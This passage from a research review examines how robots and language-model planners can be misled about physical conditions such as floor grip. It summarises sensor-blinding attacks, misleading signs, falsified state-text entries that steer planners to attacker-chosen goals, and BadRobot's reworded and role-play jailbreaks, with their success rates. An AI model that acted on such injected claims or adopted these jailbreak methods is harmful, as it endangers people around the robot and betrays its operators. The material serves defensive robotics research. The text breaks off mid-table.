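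A robot can push sideways with a free foot without falling. Suppose the testing foot carries a tenth of the robot's weight. When it starts to slide, the sideways force on it is μ times that tenth. The other feet must resist the same force, but they carry nine-tenths of the weight. If the floor is the same under every foot, they use only a ninth of their available grip. They keep a safe margin as long as the testing foot carries well under half the weight. A lightly loaded foot may not give quite the same coefficient as a full step, since the friction of rubber depends on how hard it presses. For a humanoid, the same test would mean balancing on one leg on a floor that may be slippery.

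On soft ground, a robot can test the surface as part of each step. *Adaptive Locomotion on Mud through Proprioceptive Sensing of Substrate Properties* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small robot that pulls itself through mud with two flippers. It pushes each flipper in at 0.1 m/s, estimates the strength of the mud from the motor current, and then makes the rest of the stroke at 0.5 m/s. Mud with 53.8% water could let a shallow flipper slip, while mud with 45.9% water could trap a deep one. The robot avoided both failures by adjusting the flipper depth to its estimate. This works in mud because the mud resists the flipper before the robot has put its full effort into the stroke, an early signal that a hard floor doesn't provide.

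### Looking before touching

Cameras are useful because they can assess a floor before the robot touches it. Peng and colleagues' system uses them, as does one version of the patented method, which derives a friction value from a map that marks terrain as loose, solid or wet. Both rely on features that usually correlate with grip, such as shine or the look of a material, but a dry, polished floor can shine like a wet one.

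Even a perfect picture can fail to show how a floor will affect a robot's movement. The mud robot's builders point out that differences in composition and compaction affect movement a great deal but are hard to distinguish by eye. Pictures are also often imperfect, and the SlipSense researchers warn that maps made by vision fail when something blocks the view or visibility is poor, as it might be in a corridor at night.

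Some road-weather sensors detect water and ice without touching the surface. They shine near-infrared light at the road, and because water and ice absorb it differently, the reflected light shows which is present and roughly how thick the layer is. This is the most direct check on the running example, because a robot with such a sensor could detect from some distance away that a mopped floor listed as dry is wet.

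Checking whether a floor is wet doesn't show how much grip it has. Rough tiles can be safe when wet. The acrylic boards in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.19 and were slippery because of a dry powder. A wetness sensor would correctly report them as dry, and a log entry listing them as dry would be true, but a robot that relied on either could slip.

### Braking reports on runways

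Pilots have the same problem when they land on a wet or snowy runway. They can't feel the surface until the wheels touch it, and by then they may have little room to abort the landing. So they rely partly on braking action reports, in which crews that have just landed rate the braking on a scale from good to nil. These reports have better provenance than most physical-context claims because they come from people who were on the surface a few minutes earlier. But the reporting crew may have flown a different aircraft, and a crew that braked gently, like a cautious robot, has learned little about how much grip the surface offers.

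Airports can also send out a vehicle that measures runway friction. The US Federal Aviation Administration no longer recommends giving pilots these measurements, because they don't reliably predict how well an aircraft will brake. The test wheel differs from an aircraft tyre in surface, load and speed.

On 8 December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in snow at Chicago Midway, ran off the end of the runway and hit a car on the road outside, killing a six-year-old boy. The crew had received reports of fair braking on one part of the runway and poor braking on another. The National Transportation Safety Board named the pilots' delay in using reverse thrust, rather than the reports, as the probable cause. It also criticised the onboard computer that turned the braking rating into a stopping margin, because it didn't show the pilots the assumptions behind its result, and faulted the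 airline for not adding a safety margin for uncertainty.

Nobody lied to the crew at Midway, but the case resembles the step where a robot's software converts a word such as "dry" or "fair" into a number. The computer gave the crew a margin in feet, which looks much more certain than another pilot's rating. After the accident, the Board recommended that crews assess the landing distance before every landing, use the most conservative interpretation of the runway's condition and allow a margin of at least 15%.

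### Other claims about the physical world

Somebody might misstate properties other than grip to a robot, and some of them are much easier to check. The table assumes that the delivery robot has wheels, cameras, a small arm and a thermal camera, but no specialist instruments.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | When the evidence comes | Is the test safe? | For this robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
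| The floor has good grip | Braking or pushing until the wheels nearly slip | During contact, often after a slip has begun | Usually at a crawl, not at working speed | Checkable only by acting |
| The ramp can carry the robot | Putting weight on it gradually | After the robot has put some weight on it | Only if the ramp gives way slowly enough for the robot to back off | Checkable only by acting |
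| The box weighs 1 kg | The force needed to lift it a centimetre | After gripping, before carrying | Usually | Checkable only by acting |
| The pan is cool | A thermal image | Before touching | Yes, though shiny hot metal can look cooler than it is | Checkable beforehand |
| Nobody is round the corner | A view of the space behind the corner | Before entering, if the robot slows down to look | Yes, at low speed | Checkable beforehand |
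| The bottle contains water | A chemical analysis | Before pouring, with an instrument the robot lacks | Opening the bottle could expose people to the contents | Not checkable |
| The power is off | A reading from a voltage tester | Before touching, with an instrument the robot lacks | Touching the conductor could be the accident | Not checkable |

The last column depends on the robot as much as on the claim. If the robot had a voltage tester, the last row would change to "checkable beforehand" for the kinds of circuit the tester can handle. Without its thermal camera, the robot would have to touch the pan or rely on what it is told about it.

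The robot can check some claims only by acting, and some of these tests are riskier than others. Lifting a box by a centimetre is easy to undo, and if the box turns out to weigh 2 kg, the robot can put it down and grip it harder. A ramp may hold half the robot's weight but collapse under all of it, so a partial test gives only a lower bound on the ramp's strength, just as gentle braking gives only a lower bound on friction. A load rating painted on the ramp doesn't solve this, because the rating is another claim that could be false.

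A robot can easily look round a corner, but what it sees quickly goes out of date, because somebody may walk into the space a second later. A floor changes more slowly, but the robot's measurement of it is out of date once someone has cleaned it.

This robot can't verify claims about what is in the bottle or whether the power supply is live. A closer look doesn't help much, since some dangerous liquids look like water and a live wire looks like a dead one. The robot can judge these claims only by their source, which may be a label, a person or another system.

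### When the sensors are the target

All these checks assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor readings. Lu and colleagues tested vision-language-action models against eight kinds of sensor attack, six on cameras and two on microphones, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. The attackers had no knowledge of the models' internals.

Four models each controlled a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and place it. Without an attack, they completed 5, 8, 10 and 10 of 10 trials. With a laser shining into the camera, all four failed every trial. With projected light, they completed 2 of 40 trials in total. The failures included dropped objects, wrong grasps, collisions and erratic movements.

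Lu and colleagues meant these attacks to make a task fail, which is easier than making a camera show a chosen falsehood, and they didn't try to make a wet surface look dry. But if a robot uses its camera to check the cleaning log, blinding the camera removes that check. If the software then relies on the log alone, the attacker needs only a laser and a false entry. The researchers also retrained the models on a mixture of normal and disturbed images. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate by up to about 60 percentage points under medium-strength attacks and lowered performance without attacks by about 3% on average. The retraining teaches a model to keep working with a damaged image, but not to detect that the image is false.

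Contact sensing seems harder to fool from a distance because it responds to actual wheel slip, though one of the camera attacks gives some reason for doubt. It uses ultrasound to make the motion sensor in a stabilised camera register false movement, and the stabiliser blurs the picture by correcting for it. SlipSense also uses inertial motion sensors, as does Komarraju and colleagues' robot. The attacks covered only cameras and microphones, so it remains untested whether sound could make a robot's slip detector raise false alarms or miss a real slip.

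## Why planners accept what they are told

A planner that has been falsely told a floor is dry may have evidence that it is wet before the robot reaches it, such as a shine in the camera image or a conflicting log entry. Planners often don't use this evidence, partly because of how software passes information to the model and partly because of the model itself.

### One input for every source

A planner built on a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's task, the state text and perhaps a speech transcript as a single sequence of text. Developers usually put markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's rules more weight. But the model learns this preference from examples, and no separate mechanism stops a line in the state text from changing the plan as much as a rule does. The markers may also be too coarse to separate a camera reading from a cleaner's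 log entry within the state text.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for state text in which each entry lists an object, its current state and the states it could have. For the mopped corridor, the entry might list the floor, its current state as "dry", and its possible states as "dry" and "wet". The format has no field for who supplied the value, when they supplied it or how sure they were. Software that checked the current state against the possible states would accept "dry" because it is one of them. Adding the missing fields as provenance labels is one possible defence, but the labels help only if the planner responds to them.

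Text that a camera picks up comes with even less information about its source. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that a vision-language model receives an official warning, an advertisement and a planted notice all as pixels. A robot has to heed a real wet-floor warning without obeying every sign that someone prints, a problem they call trust boundary confusion. They classify signs by their consequences rather than by their wording, because the same direction sign can lead a vehicle around a roadblock or over a cliff.

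Chang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on image editing and household robot tasks. Each model received a user's order and an image with either a helpful sign, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use, or a misleading one. For the robot tasks, they built 400 combinations of orders and signs from 25 scenes and ran 100 of them. They counted a sign as effective if the text of the new plan was closer to the sign's goal than to the user's.

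The models could read the signs well but often used them in fewer than 10% of decisions, so they could easily ignore a real warning. Models with better spatial perception responded more to signs, but more to misleading signs than to helpful ones. The scoring compares the wording of plans, so it measures success at the planning level and may count a small change as a hijacked plan. The combination of ignoring helpful signs and following misleading ones is still worrying, because making a model respond more or less to all signs would fix one error and worsen the other. Six existing defences had this problem and made the agents miss helpful signs.

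### Plans for things that are not there

A planner can go wrong even when its input already contains the contradicting evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the room, and asked for a formal statement of the goal, which other software would turn into actions. They made the task inconsistent with the room in 2,574 test inputs across two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

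One variation added an absent object to the task. Another removed an object that the task needed from the room's list. The most extreme variation replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated room, so the right response was to produce no plan. The table shows the percentage of objects in the output that did not exist in the room, for some of the models in VirtualHome.

| Model | Matching task and room | Absent object added to the task | Needed object removed from the room | Unrelated room |
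|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The larger models mostly ignored absent objects that were irrelevant to the task. But when the task depended on something missing, most of them planned as if it were there. In the unrelated room, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about twice as often with its reasoning mode on as with it off. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that more reasoning doesn't necessarily help a planner notice a false premise, and can instead lead it to assume the missing object is there.

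Some plans didn't name the missing object but were still wrong. When a task called for a washing machine and the room had none, one model's plan turned on the shower. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models aren't blindly copying the task, but can't reliably reject an impossible one. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash explicitly refused such tasks, and it didn't always do so.

Specific feedback helped most. In the unrelated room, 66% of the absent objects appeared in Llama 3 8B's output. This fell to 59% when the model received general guidance to correct itself, and to 25% when the feedback named the objects that didn't exist. Ordinary software can produce that kind of feedback by comparing a plan with a list of objects, but it can't detect a false claim in the list itself, such as a wet floor described as dry.

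In HEAL, the order conflicted with the room description, which was the planner's reference for what existed. A false claim in the state text corrupts the reference itself, so the planner may have no contradiction to find. HEAL also covers only objects, not attributes such as wetness, and all of its models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

### Checking takes an action

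In HEAL, the planner only had to compare two passages of text. A robot in a building usually has to go and look to check a claim, and many agents have no built-in requirement to do that. Some also have no way to report that a premise was false. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard tests of robots that navigate by verbal instructions assume the target exists. An agent built for those tests can move or stop at a target, but it can't report that the target is missing.

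People often give such instructions by honest mistake. Su and colleagues cite a memory study in which people misremembered where an item was in about one in seven attempts. The team took instructions for finding objects in scanned buildings and used a language model to replace each target with a plausible object that wasn't in the room. A vision model then checked images of the room to confirm that the object was absent. People reviewed 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The agent had to reach the right room, search it and report whether the object was there. The main test used 718 pairs of true and false instructions in buildings that the agents had not trained on.

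Adding a "not found" option to existing agents didn't make them reliable. DUET, which learned navigation from example routes, reached the right room in 53.8% of trials, and both reached it and gave the right answer in 33.8%. For MapGPT, a language-model agent that builds a map as it goes, the figures were 30.0% and 14.0%. Once in the right room, DUET therefore judged the instruction correctly about 63% of the time and MapGPT about 47%. Half of the instructions were false, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

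Su and colleagues also built their own agent, ROAM, which has to gather evidence before it answers. It can report an object as found only when an object detector is confident enough, and as missing only when its search meets a stopping rule or it runs out of places to look or steps to take. The GPT-4o version reached the room and answered correctly in 41.4% of trials, the best result in the study. But in the trials where it reached the room, it was right about 66% of the time, only slightly more often than DUET.

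Making a planner look is not enough if it searches badly. With GPT-3.5, ROAM sometimes reported an object as missing when it was there. In 55.7% of those errors it had failed to reach the room, and in 31.0% it had failed to recognise the object. Agents trained on example searches may also give up early, because many different routes are reasonable and no clear signal marks the end of a search.

A robot can finish searching for a plate by looking at every surface in the room. To confirm a floor's grip, it has to brake on the floor, and a new wet patch may start a metre further on. A planner that treated not having slipped yet as confirmation of grip would make the same mistake as an agent that stops searching after one shelf.

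### Details that the order supplies

Planners also depend on incidental details in an order, including some that a robot could find out for itself. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions by removing information they judged unnecessary. For example, they cut "with the microwave" from an instruction to heat bread, and "from the fridge" from an instruction to fetch a cup. Human annotators had to agree that each shorter version meant the same thing and that the robot could still carry it out.

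Across six agents in the AI2-THOR home simulator, task success was an average of 19.65% lower with the shortened instructions than with the full ones, and the rate of empty plans rose by 54.10%. Some of the cuts may have removed useful information after all. One example removes the mention of the fridge from an instruction to put a cup back there, so the instruction works only if the robot knows where the cup came from.

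VagueBench shows that planners rely on descriptive phrases in an order instead of finding things out. A false phrase might have the same effect, though the benchmark contains no false details and so doesn't show that a planner would believe one. If an order mentions in passing that the corridor has dried, a planner that relies on such remarks has less reason to look at the camera image.

### When words and images disagree

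If the text describes a floor as dry and the image shows a puddle, the planner has to weigh one against the other. Evidence for the common worry that models favour the text is mixed, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of model and the purpose of the text.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small comparison on three vision-language models. They added an absent object to the task and described the room by image, by text or by both. Qwen-VL 7B included the absent object in 31.8% of cases with the image alone, 30.3% with the text alone and 24.4% with both, and the other two models followed the same pattern. An image can therefore help a model resist a false premise in an order, even when the model already has a written description of the room. The image and the text agreed about the room, however, so the test doesn't show which one a model follows when they conflict.

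A model can also rightly rely on the image when the words are false. In Steinberg and Gal's work on false safety alerts, for instance, the alerts failed more often when the models could check them against the camera image. Chang and colleagues' study supports the worry about text, but it concerns commands. When a typed order conflicted with a sign in the image, the models often followed the order, although they had read the sign correctly. Following the order is right if the sign is a prank but wrong if it warns of a wet floor.

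Vision-language-action models add a further complication because some of them hardly use the words. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested robot arms in simulation with reworded instructions. Rewording changed the success of ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations, by less than 1% on average, probably because ACT ignores its language input. At the other extreme, the success of the vision-language-action model π0.5 on two-armed tasks fell by 63.6% with reworded instructions, 72.2% with no instructions, 87.8% with instructions for a different task and 91.2% with random words.

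*LangForce* (2026) offers an explanation for why a policy might learn to ignore words. Researchers trained one model on robot demonstrations with the instructions and another without them. The model without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, close to the other model's 0.08. In most of the recorded scenes, the picture alone was a good guide to what the robot did next, so training gave the model little reason to use the words. But the model without instructions succeeded in almost none of the tests in simulated scenes that looked different. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports that models with high scores fail to respond to changes in meaning, and that trivial changes to the surroundings can make them fail.

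A robot that ignored words would be safe from a false report that a floor is dry, but it would also miss a true report that the floor is wet. A conflict between words and image protects a robot only when the image is clear. A missing plate leaves an obvious gap on the table, but a wet floor may differ from a polished one only by a faint reflection. If the log says the floor is definitely dry, a planner that weighed both sources sensibly could still choose the log.

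### A danger in plain view

Even if the image shows the water clearly, the planner still has to work out that water means less grip, that less grip means a longer stopping distance, and that the robot should slow down before the turn. *EnvTrap* tests whether robot models make this kind of adjustment, using rearranged objects rather than false statements.

The researchers built 143 task templates, each with three layouts. In the safe layout of one desk-clearing task, the robot can remove an object without harm. In the trap layout, the same object supports a heavy one, which falls when the robot removes its support. The third layout, the null-trap, puts the heavy object beside the support, so the scene looks just as unusual but the danger is gone. The instruction is the same in all three layouts, and the robot can see its target in both the safe and the trap layouts. Before using a set of layouts,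 the researchers confirmed in simulation that the ordinary action caused harm only in the trap layout, and that the trap didn't go off by itself.

The tests covered five action policies, four of them vision-language-action models, and two world models, which predict how a scene will change. All seven models identified the right object every time. They succeeded in 80.0% to 95.7% of the safe layouts and caused the hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of the traps, but in at most 1.4% of the null-traps. The null-trap results make it unlikely that the models failed just because the scene looked odd. They mostly did the same thing in the traps as in the safe layouts, with between 82.9% and 90.0% of their actions identical.

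People easily recognised the same hazards. Ten volunteers judged 30 scenes from an image and the instruction, and their balanced accuracy, which weights safe and hazardous scenes equally, was 95.7%.

On real robots, three of the models caused the hazard in 82.4% of 420 trap trials, compared with 1.2% of null-trap trials. They completed the task in only 59.0% of the safe trials, so they usually set off the trap even though they often failed at the task. In one of the seven kinds of trap, as in the corridor case, the harm comes from speed. The robot moves a loosely held cup too fast, and the cup slips out of the gripper. The three models dropped or threw the object in 70% to 85% of those trials.

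The researchers acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether a model failed to predict the harm, misperceived the scene or moved badly. Their defence offers a clue. They placed a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, between the policy and the robot to judge each action from the image and block dangerous ones. Without this guard, OpenVLA set off 80.0% of the traps and π0 set off 92.9%. With a guard that was prompted to reason about safety but given no special training, the average rate fell to 20.3%. After the guard was trained on EnvTrap's own examples, the rate fell to 7.1%.

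The guard's success suggests that the image contained enough information to reveal most of the hazards, and that an off-the-shelf model could use it when asked to check for them. The policies included no such check. But the untrained guard was overcautious. With it, the robots completed only 67.2% of the safe tasks, compared with 81.4% for OpenVLA and 95.7% for π0 without any guard.

The guard can't detect some false claims from an image. It can judge that a tower of objects will fall, because the support is visible, but not that a clear film of detergent has made a floor slippery. If it also received the log entry, it would have the same reason as the planner to treat the floor as dry.

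### Do these models reason about physics?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current tests can't show whether vision-language-action models reason about the physical world at all. They divide a robot's task into two parts. One is to work out what the scene and the instruction mean, and the other is to choose an action that suits the physical conditions, such as mass and friction. A developer who expects general knowledge from pictures and text to be enough for good robot control is in effect assuming that

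P(action | meaning, physical conditions) ≈ P(action | meaning)

In tasks that involve only text, physical conditions make almost no difference to what a model does once the meaning is clear. This is a bad assumption for a robot driving down a corridor. The order to drive to the end and turn means the same thing on a wet floor as on a dry one, but the robot has to turn more slowly on the wet one.

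Chen and colleagues mainly criticise the success rate, the usual measure of these models. A robot that succeeds may have handled the physics well, or it may have recognised a situation close to its training data and repeated the matching motion. Developers also call an object new if it is missing from the robot demonstrations, although the underlying vision-language model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of it. The usual tests also contain no impossible, unsafe or contradictory instructions. Some vision-language models can recognise an instruction that can't be carried out, but training them to output robot motion may damage that ability, and a test with only sensible instructions would not reveal the loss.

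When RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, found the right object but misjudged how a pen would roll or where a banana's weight lay, its developers attributed these errors to the range of the robot's training data. Chen and colleagues accept that this could be right, but argue that the tests couldn't distinguish it from a deeper problem, that the models have no specific mechanism for learning physical properties such as friction.

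Their strongest claim, that training on still images and text can't capture properties such as friction even in principle, goes too far. Such training can't supply the exact grip of a particular floor, but written text contains a great deal about what happens on wet floors. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o lowered its friction estimates for wet and oily surfaces, which is a useful association, though a rough one. Vision-language-action models also train on robot demonstrations, which include the results of physical contact, although usually without a friction value attached.

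*From Intention to Execution* (2025) offers the best reply to the claim about testing, though it came out a year earlier. It reports separate scores for whether a robot set out to do the right thing and whether it finished the task. Most models built on vision-language models scored 80% to 100% on intention but far lower on task success. So researchers can at least partly separate understanding from execution by watching what the robot does. The result also supports Chen and colleagues' view that a model can understand an order and still fail to carry it out. They would object that the scores show where a model fails but not why, since a missed grasp could come from bad physics, a bad estimate of position or imprecision.

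*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* argues for one of those other explanations. It attributes the models' failures under new camera angles mainly to how they represent space, and less to how they model physics. A correction with about 4,000 parameters raised success from 48.5% to 87.1% on simulated tasks with a changed viewpoint. Since such a small correction restored performance, the models could probably already handle the objects. But moving a camera doesn't change the forces the robot needs, so this experiment can't show how a model would perform on a floor that has become slippery.

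EnvTrap comes closer to the kind of test that Chen and colleagues want, because it changes only a physical relation and keeps the instruction and the objects fixed. BeTTER, a test that Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also comes closer. It makes targeted changes, such as shifts in the layout, to find out whether high scores reflect real reasoning. Both tests rely on changes that a camera can detect.

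Chen and colleagues propose going further by testing properties that people can describe but a camera can't show, such as which of two identical cups is heavier or which object is slippery. A tester would first check that the robot picks out the right object, and then that it handles the object suitably. This would be a much better test of whether words about physics affect a robot's motion, and it would also measure how exposed the robot is to false claims. To pass a version of the test for floors, a model would have to change its speed because of a word its camera couldn't confirm, and a false word would change the speed just as effectively.

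## Experiments that gave robots false statements

No published experiment appears to have tested how a robot moves after being told that a slippery floor is safe. In one of the closest studies, researchers altered a few entries in the state text given to planners, which then went after the wrong object or headed for the wrong place. In another, a simulated home robot received false warnings of danger.

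*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, suggests one reason for the gap. Both depend strongly on the robot's physical surroundings, but most safety research still focuses on how models respond to text. Peng and colleagues came close to testing a false claim about the floor. They gave the policy controlling a simulated robot a friction value that was too high, and the robot fell more often. But they supplied the value directly, so the experiment didn't test whether a planner would accept a false one.

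### False entries in the state text

Liu and colleagues, whose August 2026 paper introduced environment state-text injection, tested the attack in three simulated settings. They used three language models as planners: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus. The planner writes a short program for a household task in ProgPrompt, guides a robot arm in VoxPoser, and guides a household robot in the home simulator AI2-THOR.

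Each task ran under three conditions. In the clean condition, the planner received the user's task and the true state text. In the control condition, the researchers added harmless text of the same length and style as the attack. In the attack condition, they changed a few entries to support a goal chosen beforehand, such as a different object, a different destination or an extra action. In one AI2-THOR example, the user asked the robot to pick up bread, but the robot picked up a tomato.

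The planning-level and execution-level success rates count only changes that matched the attacker's goal and cover only tasks the robot completed in the clean condition. The table gives percentages.

| Planner | Setting | Tasks completed, clean condition | Planning-level success | Execution-level success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 45.3 | 100.0 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 25.3 | 97.4 | 42.1 |
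| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 69.3 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 36.7 | 98.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 38.7 | 91.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 70.0 | 47.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 30.0 | 91.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 41.3 | 100.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 68.7 | 100.0 | 50.5 |

On average, the false entries changed 99% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans, 97% of Qwen-3.6-Plus's and 79% of GPT-5.6-luna's. The intended outcome occurred in about 46% to 48% of trials for all three. GPT-5.6-luna's planning average was lower almost entirely because of AI2-THOR, where it adopted fewer than half of the false goals, compared with more than 90% in the other two settings.

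Some of these rates come from few trials. The percentages are consistent with 150 trials for each planner in each setting, which would mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's VoxPoser results come from only 38. The rates also apply only when the false entry is already in place. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how hard it would be to put it there, so 99% is not the chance that an attack on a working robot would succeed.

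The control condition tests whether extra text alone disrupts a planner. In AI2-THOR it had little effect, and the robots still completed 67% to 71% of their tasks. The effect was much larger in ProgPrompt. Harmless text matched to the false entries raised Qwen-3.6-Plus's task completion from 30% to 51%, while harmless text matched to a different, command-style attack cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45% to 18%. Noise like this could hardly steer a planner to one particular goal in nearly every trial, but it makes the ProgPrompt results harder to interpret than those from AI2-THOR.

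### Why many changed plans came to nothing

About half of the changed plans didn't produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing or infeasible steps in the plans and to the limits of the simulated world, where an object may be out of reach or need some other action first. They had already removed goals that were impossible in a given scene, so the failures involved feasible goals.

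No step in this process checked the false entry against the physical world. The attacks mostly failed for the same reasons that robots fail at ordinary tasks, of which these robots completed only 25% to 70%. A more capable robot would probably also be better at carrying out the attacker's plan, so these failures are weak evidence of safety.

It is also a poor guide to what would happen on the wet floor. Fetching a tomato instead of bread requires a new sequence of actions, and any of them can fail. If a false entry lists the floor as dry, the planner chooses its usual speed, which the robot can drive without difficulty, so it would carry out almost every changed plan. Whether anybody gets hurt then depends on the bend, the water and who steps into the corridor. A test that checks only whether the intended objects ended up in the intended places could miss a slide.

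The false entries also disturbed the robots' behaviour less than some cruder attacks did, so software that looked for strange plans would have had less to detect. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the false entries scored 3.01 on a measure of how far the sequence of actions departed from the clean run, compared with 4.59 for command-style text. The false entries still achieved their goal more often, in 47% of trials compared with 32%.

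### What made the entries convincing

The researchers then removed one feature of the attack at a time. Their figures for the full attack match those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in AI2-THOR, so the comparison apparently covers only that model in that simulator.

The full attack succeeded 100% of the time at the planning level and 48.1% at the execution level. These rates fell to 12.5% and 6.7% when the falsehood no longer matched the kind of entry that held it, and to 37.5% and 25.0% when the altered entries no longer had to agree with one another. Skipping a last-minute refresh of the object names and conditions lowered them only slightly, to 98.1% and 44.2%.

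The planner mostly ignored false statements in the wrong kind of state-text entry, and often ignored those that contradicted other information. But an ordinary false entry saying that a floor is dry has neither problem. "Dry" is a normal value for a floor, and in many buildings only one record mentions the floor, so no other record contradicts it.

These features seem to matter much more for changing the plan than for whether the robot then carries it out. The robot carried out about 54% of the changed plans when the entries were mismatched, 67% when they were inconsistent and 48% under the full attack. Liu and colleagues likewise caution against taking the drop in execution-level success as evidence that the features help a plan succeed once the planner has adopted it.

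### A humanoid that left its route

The attack was also tried on a real humanoid robot. The user asked it to follow a set route once and return to its starting point, and without the attack it did. With the same instruction but altered state text, it set off along the route, turned away partway round and walked towards a computer.

This test shows that a false entry can send a real robot to the wrong place. But in both conditions, the researchers wrote the description of the scene by hand and gave it to the planner as text. No perception software could produce a true entry that contradicted the false one, and the planner had no camera images to compare with the text. The researchers call the test a proof of concept and give no success rate. The robot did not move in a physically unsafe way, so the test does not show whether its balance control would have coped with a false claim about the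 ground.

### Commands and reworded orders

Liu and colleagues compared their false entries with older attacks, including *BadRobot*'s conceptual deception method, which rewords harmful orders. In 2024, *BadRobot* measured how often models responded to its 277 harmful requests with a harmful action. GPT-4-turbo did so for 25% of the plain requests and 65% of the reworded ones, GPT-4o for 24% and 49%, and GPT-3.5-turbo for 39% and 79%. *BadRobot* also tested a method that asked the model to play a role in which harm was acceptable, and another that exploited models that declined in words but issued the action anyway. On real robot arms with GPT-4-turbo as the planner, *BadRobot*'s attacks succeeded in an average of 69% of trials, compared with 23% for plain requests.

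A defence that compared a model's words with its actions barely reduced the success rate of conceptual deception, from 60% to 58% on one small model. This is unsurprising, because a model given a reworded order both agrees to it and carries it out, so its words and actions match. Training the same model on simulated physical experience helped more, lowering the rate to 49%, but it made the other two attack methods slightly more effective.

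The 2026 reruns used the goals from the state-text study instead of BadRobot's harmful requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figures. They can still be used to compare kinds of attack on the same planners. The table gives the percentage of planning-level success in AI2-THOR.

| Planner | Command placed in the state text | Conceptual deception | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|
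| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5 | 54.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 6.7 | 5.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 5.8 | 10.7 | 100.0 |

Qwen-3.6-Plus almost never followed a command hidden in its scene description, but it adopted the same goal in every trial where false facts supported that goal. Developers now train models to distrust orders that appear in data, which may explain the first result. A false fact contains no order to distrust, and a planner is supposed to act on the facts in its state text.

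The contrast was much weaker in ProgPrompt and VoxPoser, where commands changed 29% to 87% of plans, conceptual deception 67% to 92%, and false entries 91% to 100%. Conceptual deception achieved its intended outcome less often, in 6% to 45% of trials across the eight planner-setting pairs for which the paper gives a figure. Newer attacks still use rewording. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack that hides harmful goals among innocent-looking robot actions.

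### False alarms

Steinberg and Gal's study, published in April 2026, covers the opposite error, in which a false statement makes a robot too cautious. They tested four vision-language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model controlled a simulated home robot by calling functions for actions such as moving to a place, picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. It received a computer-generated picture of the room from the robot's height and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had supposedly picked up.

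The researchers put 15 short false alerts into the transcript. Eight were direct orders to stop, three of them in Chinese, and seven were claims about a hazard. The models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials without an alert, and in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials with an alert and no defence, depending on the model.

The same words stopped the robot two to four times as often when they came from an unknown voice in the audio transcript as when they came in the operator's own text message. Steinberg and Gal think the label on the transcript led the models to treat the words like a sensor reading.

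### Which alarms the robot believed

Pooled across the tests, a false report of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, and a false report of a spill stopped it in 2.4%. Steinberg and Gal's explanation is that the model could check the camera image for a spill but had no access to the motor's temperature.

Their results for individual alerts only partly support this explanation. A claimed gas leak, which a camera can't see, stopped the robot in 5.0% of trials, slightly less often than claimed smoke, which a camera can see, at 5.8%. The support is stronger on a broader measure of disruption that also counts needless calls for a person and replies in which the model acknowledges the alert instead of working. On that measure, the gas leak caused the most disruption of all 15 alerts at 59.0%, the motor reached 52.1%, and the spill caused the least at 23.6%. Claims that the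 robot can't check do seem to cause more disruption, but often without stopping the robot completely.

Direct orders to stop worked better than most of the claims. In this breakdown, the eight orders stopped the robot in 11% to 44% of trials and the seven hazard claims in 1.5% to 16%. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, with false facts more effective than commands. Differences between the studies could explain this. Robots should readily stop when ordered to, whoever gives the order, whereas Liu and colleagues' commands were to do a different task. They also put their false facts in the planner's own description of the scene, with no picture to contradict them.

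A second alert made a large difference if it differed from the first. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model stopped, for the six most effective alerts.

| Model | One alert | The same alert twice | Two different alerts |
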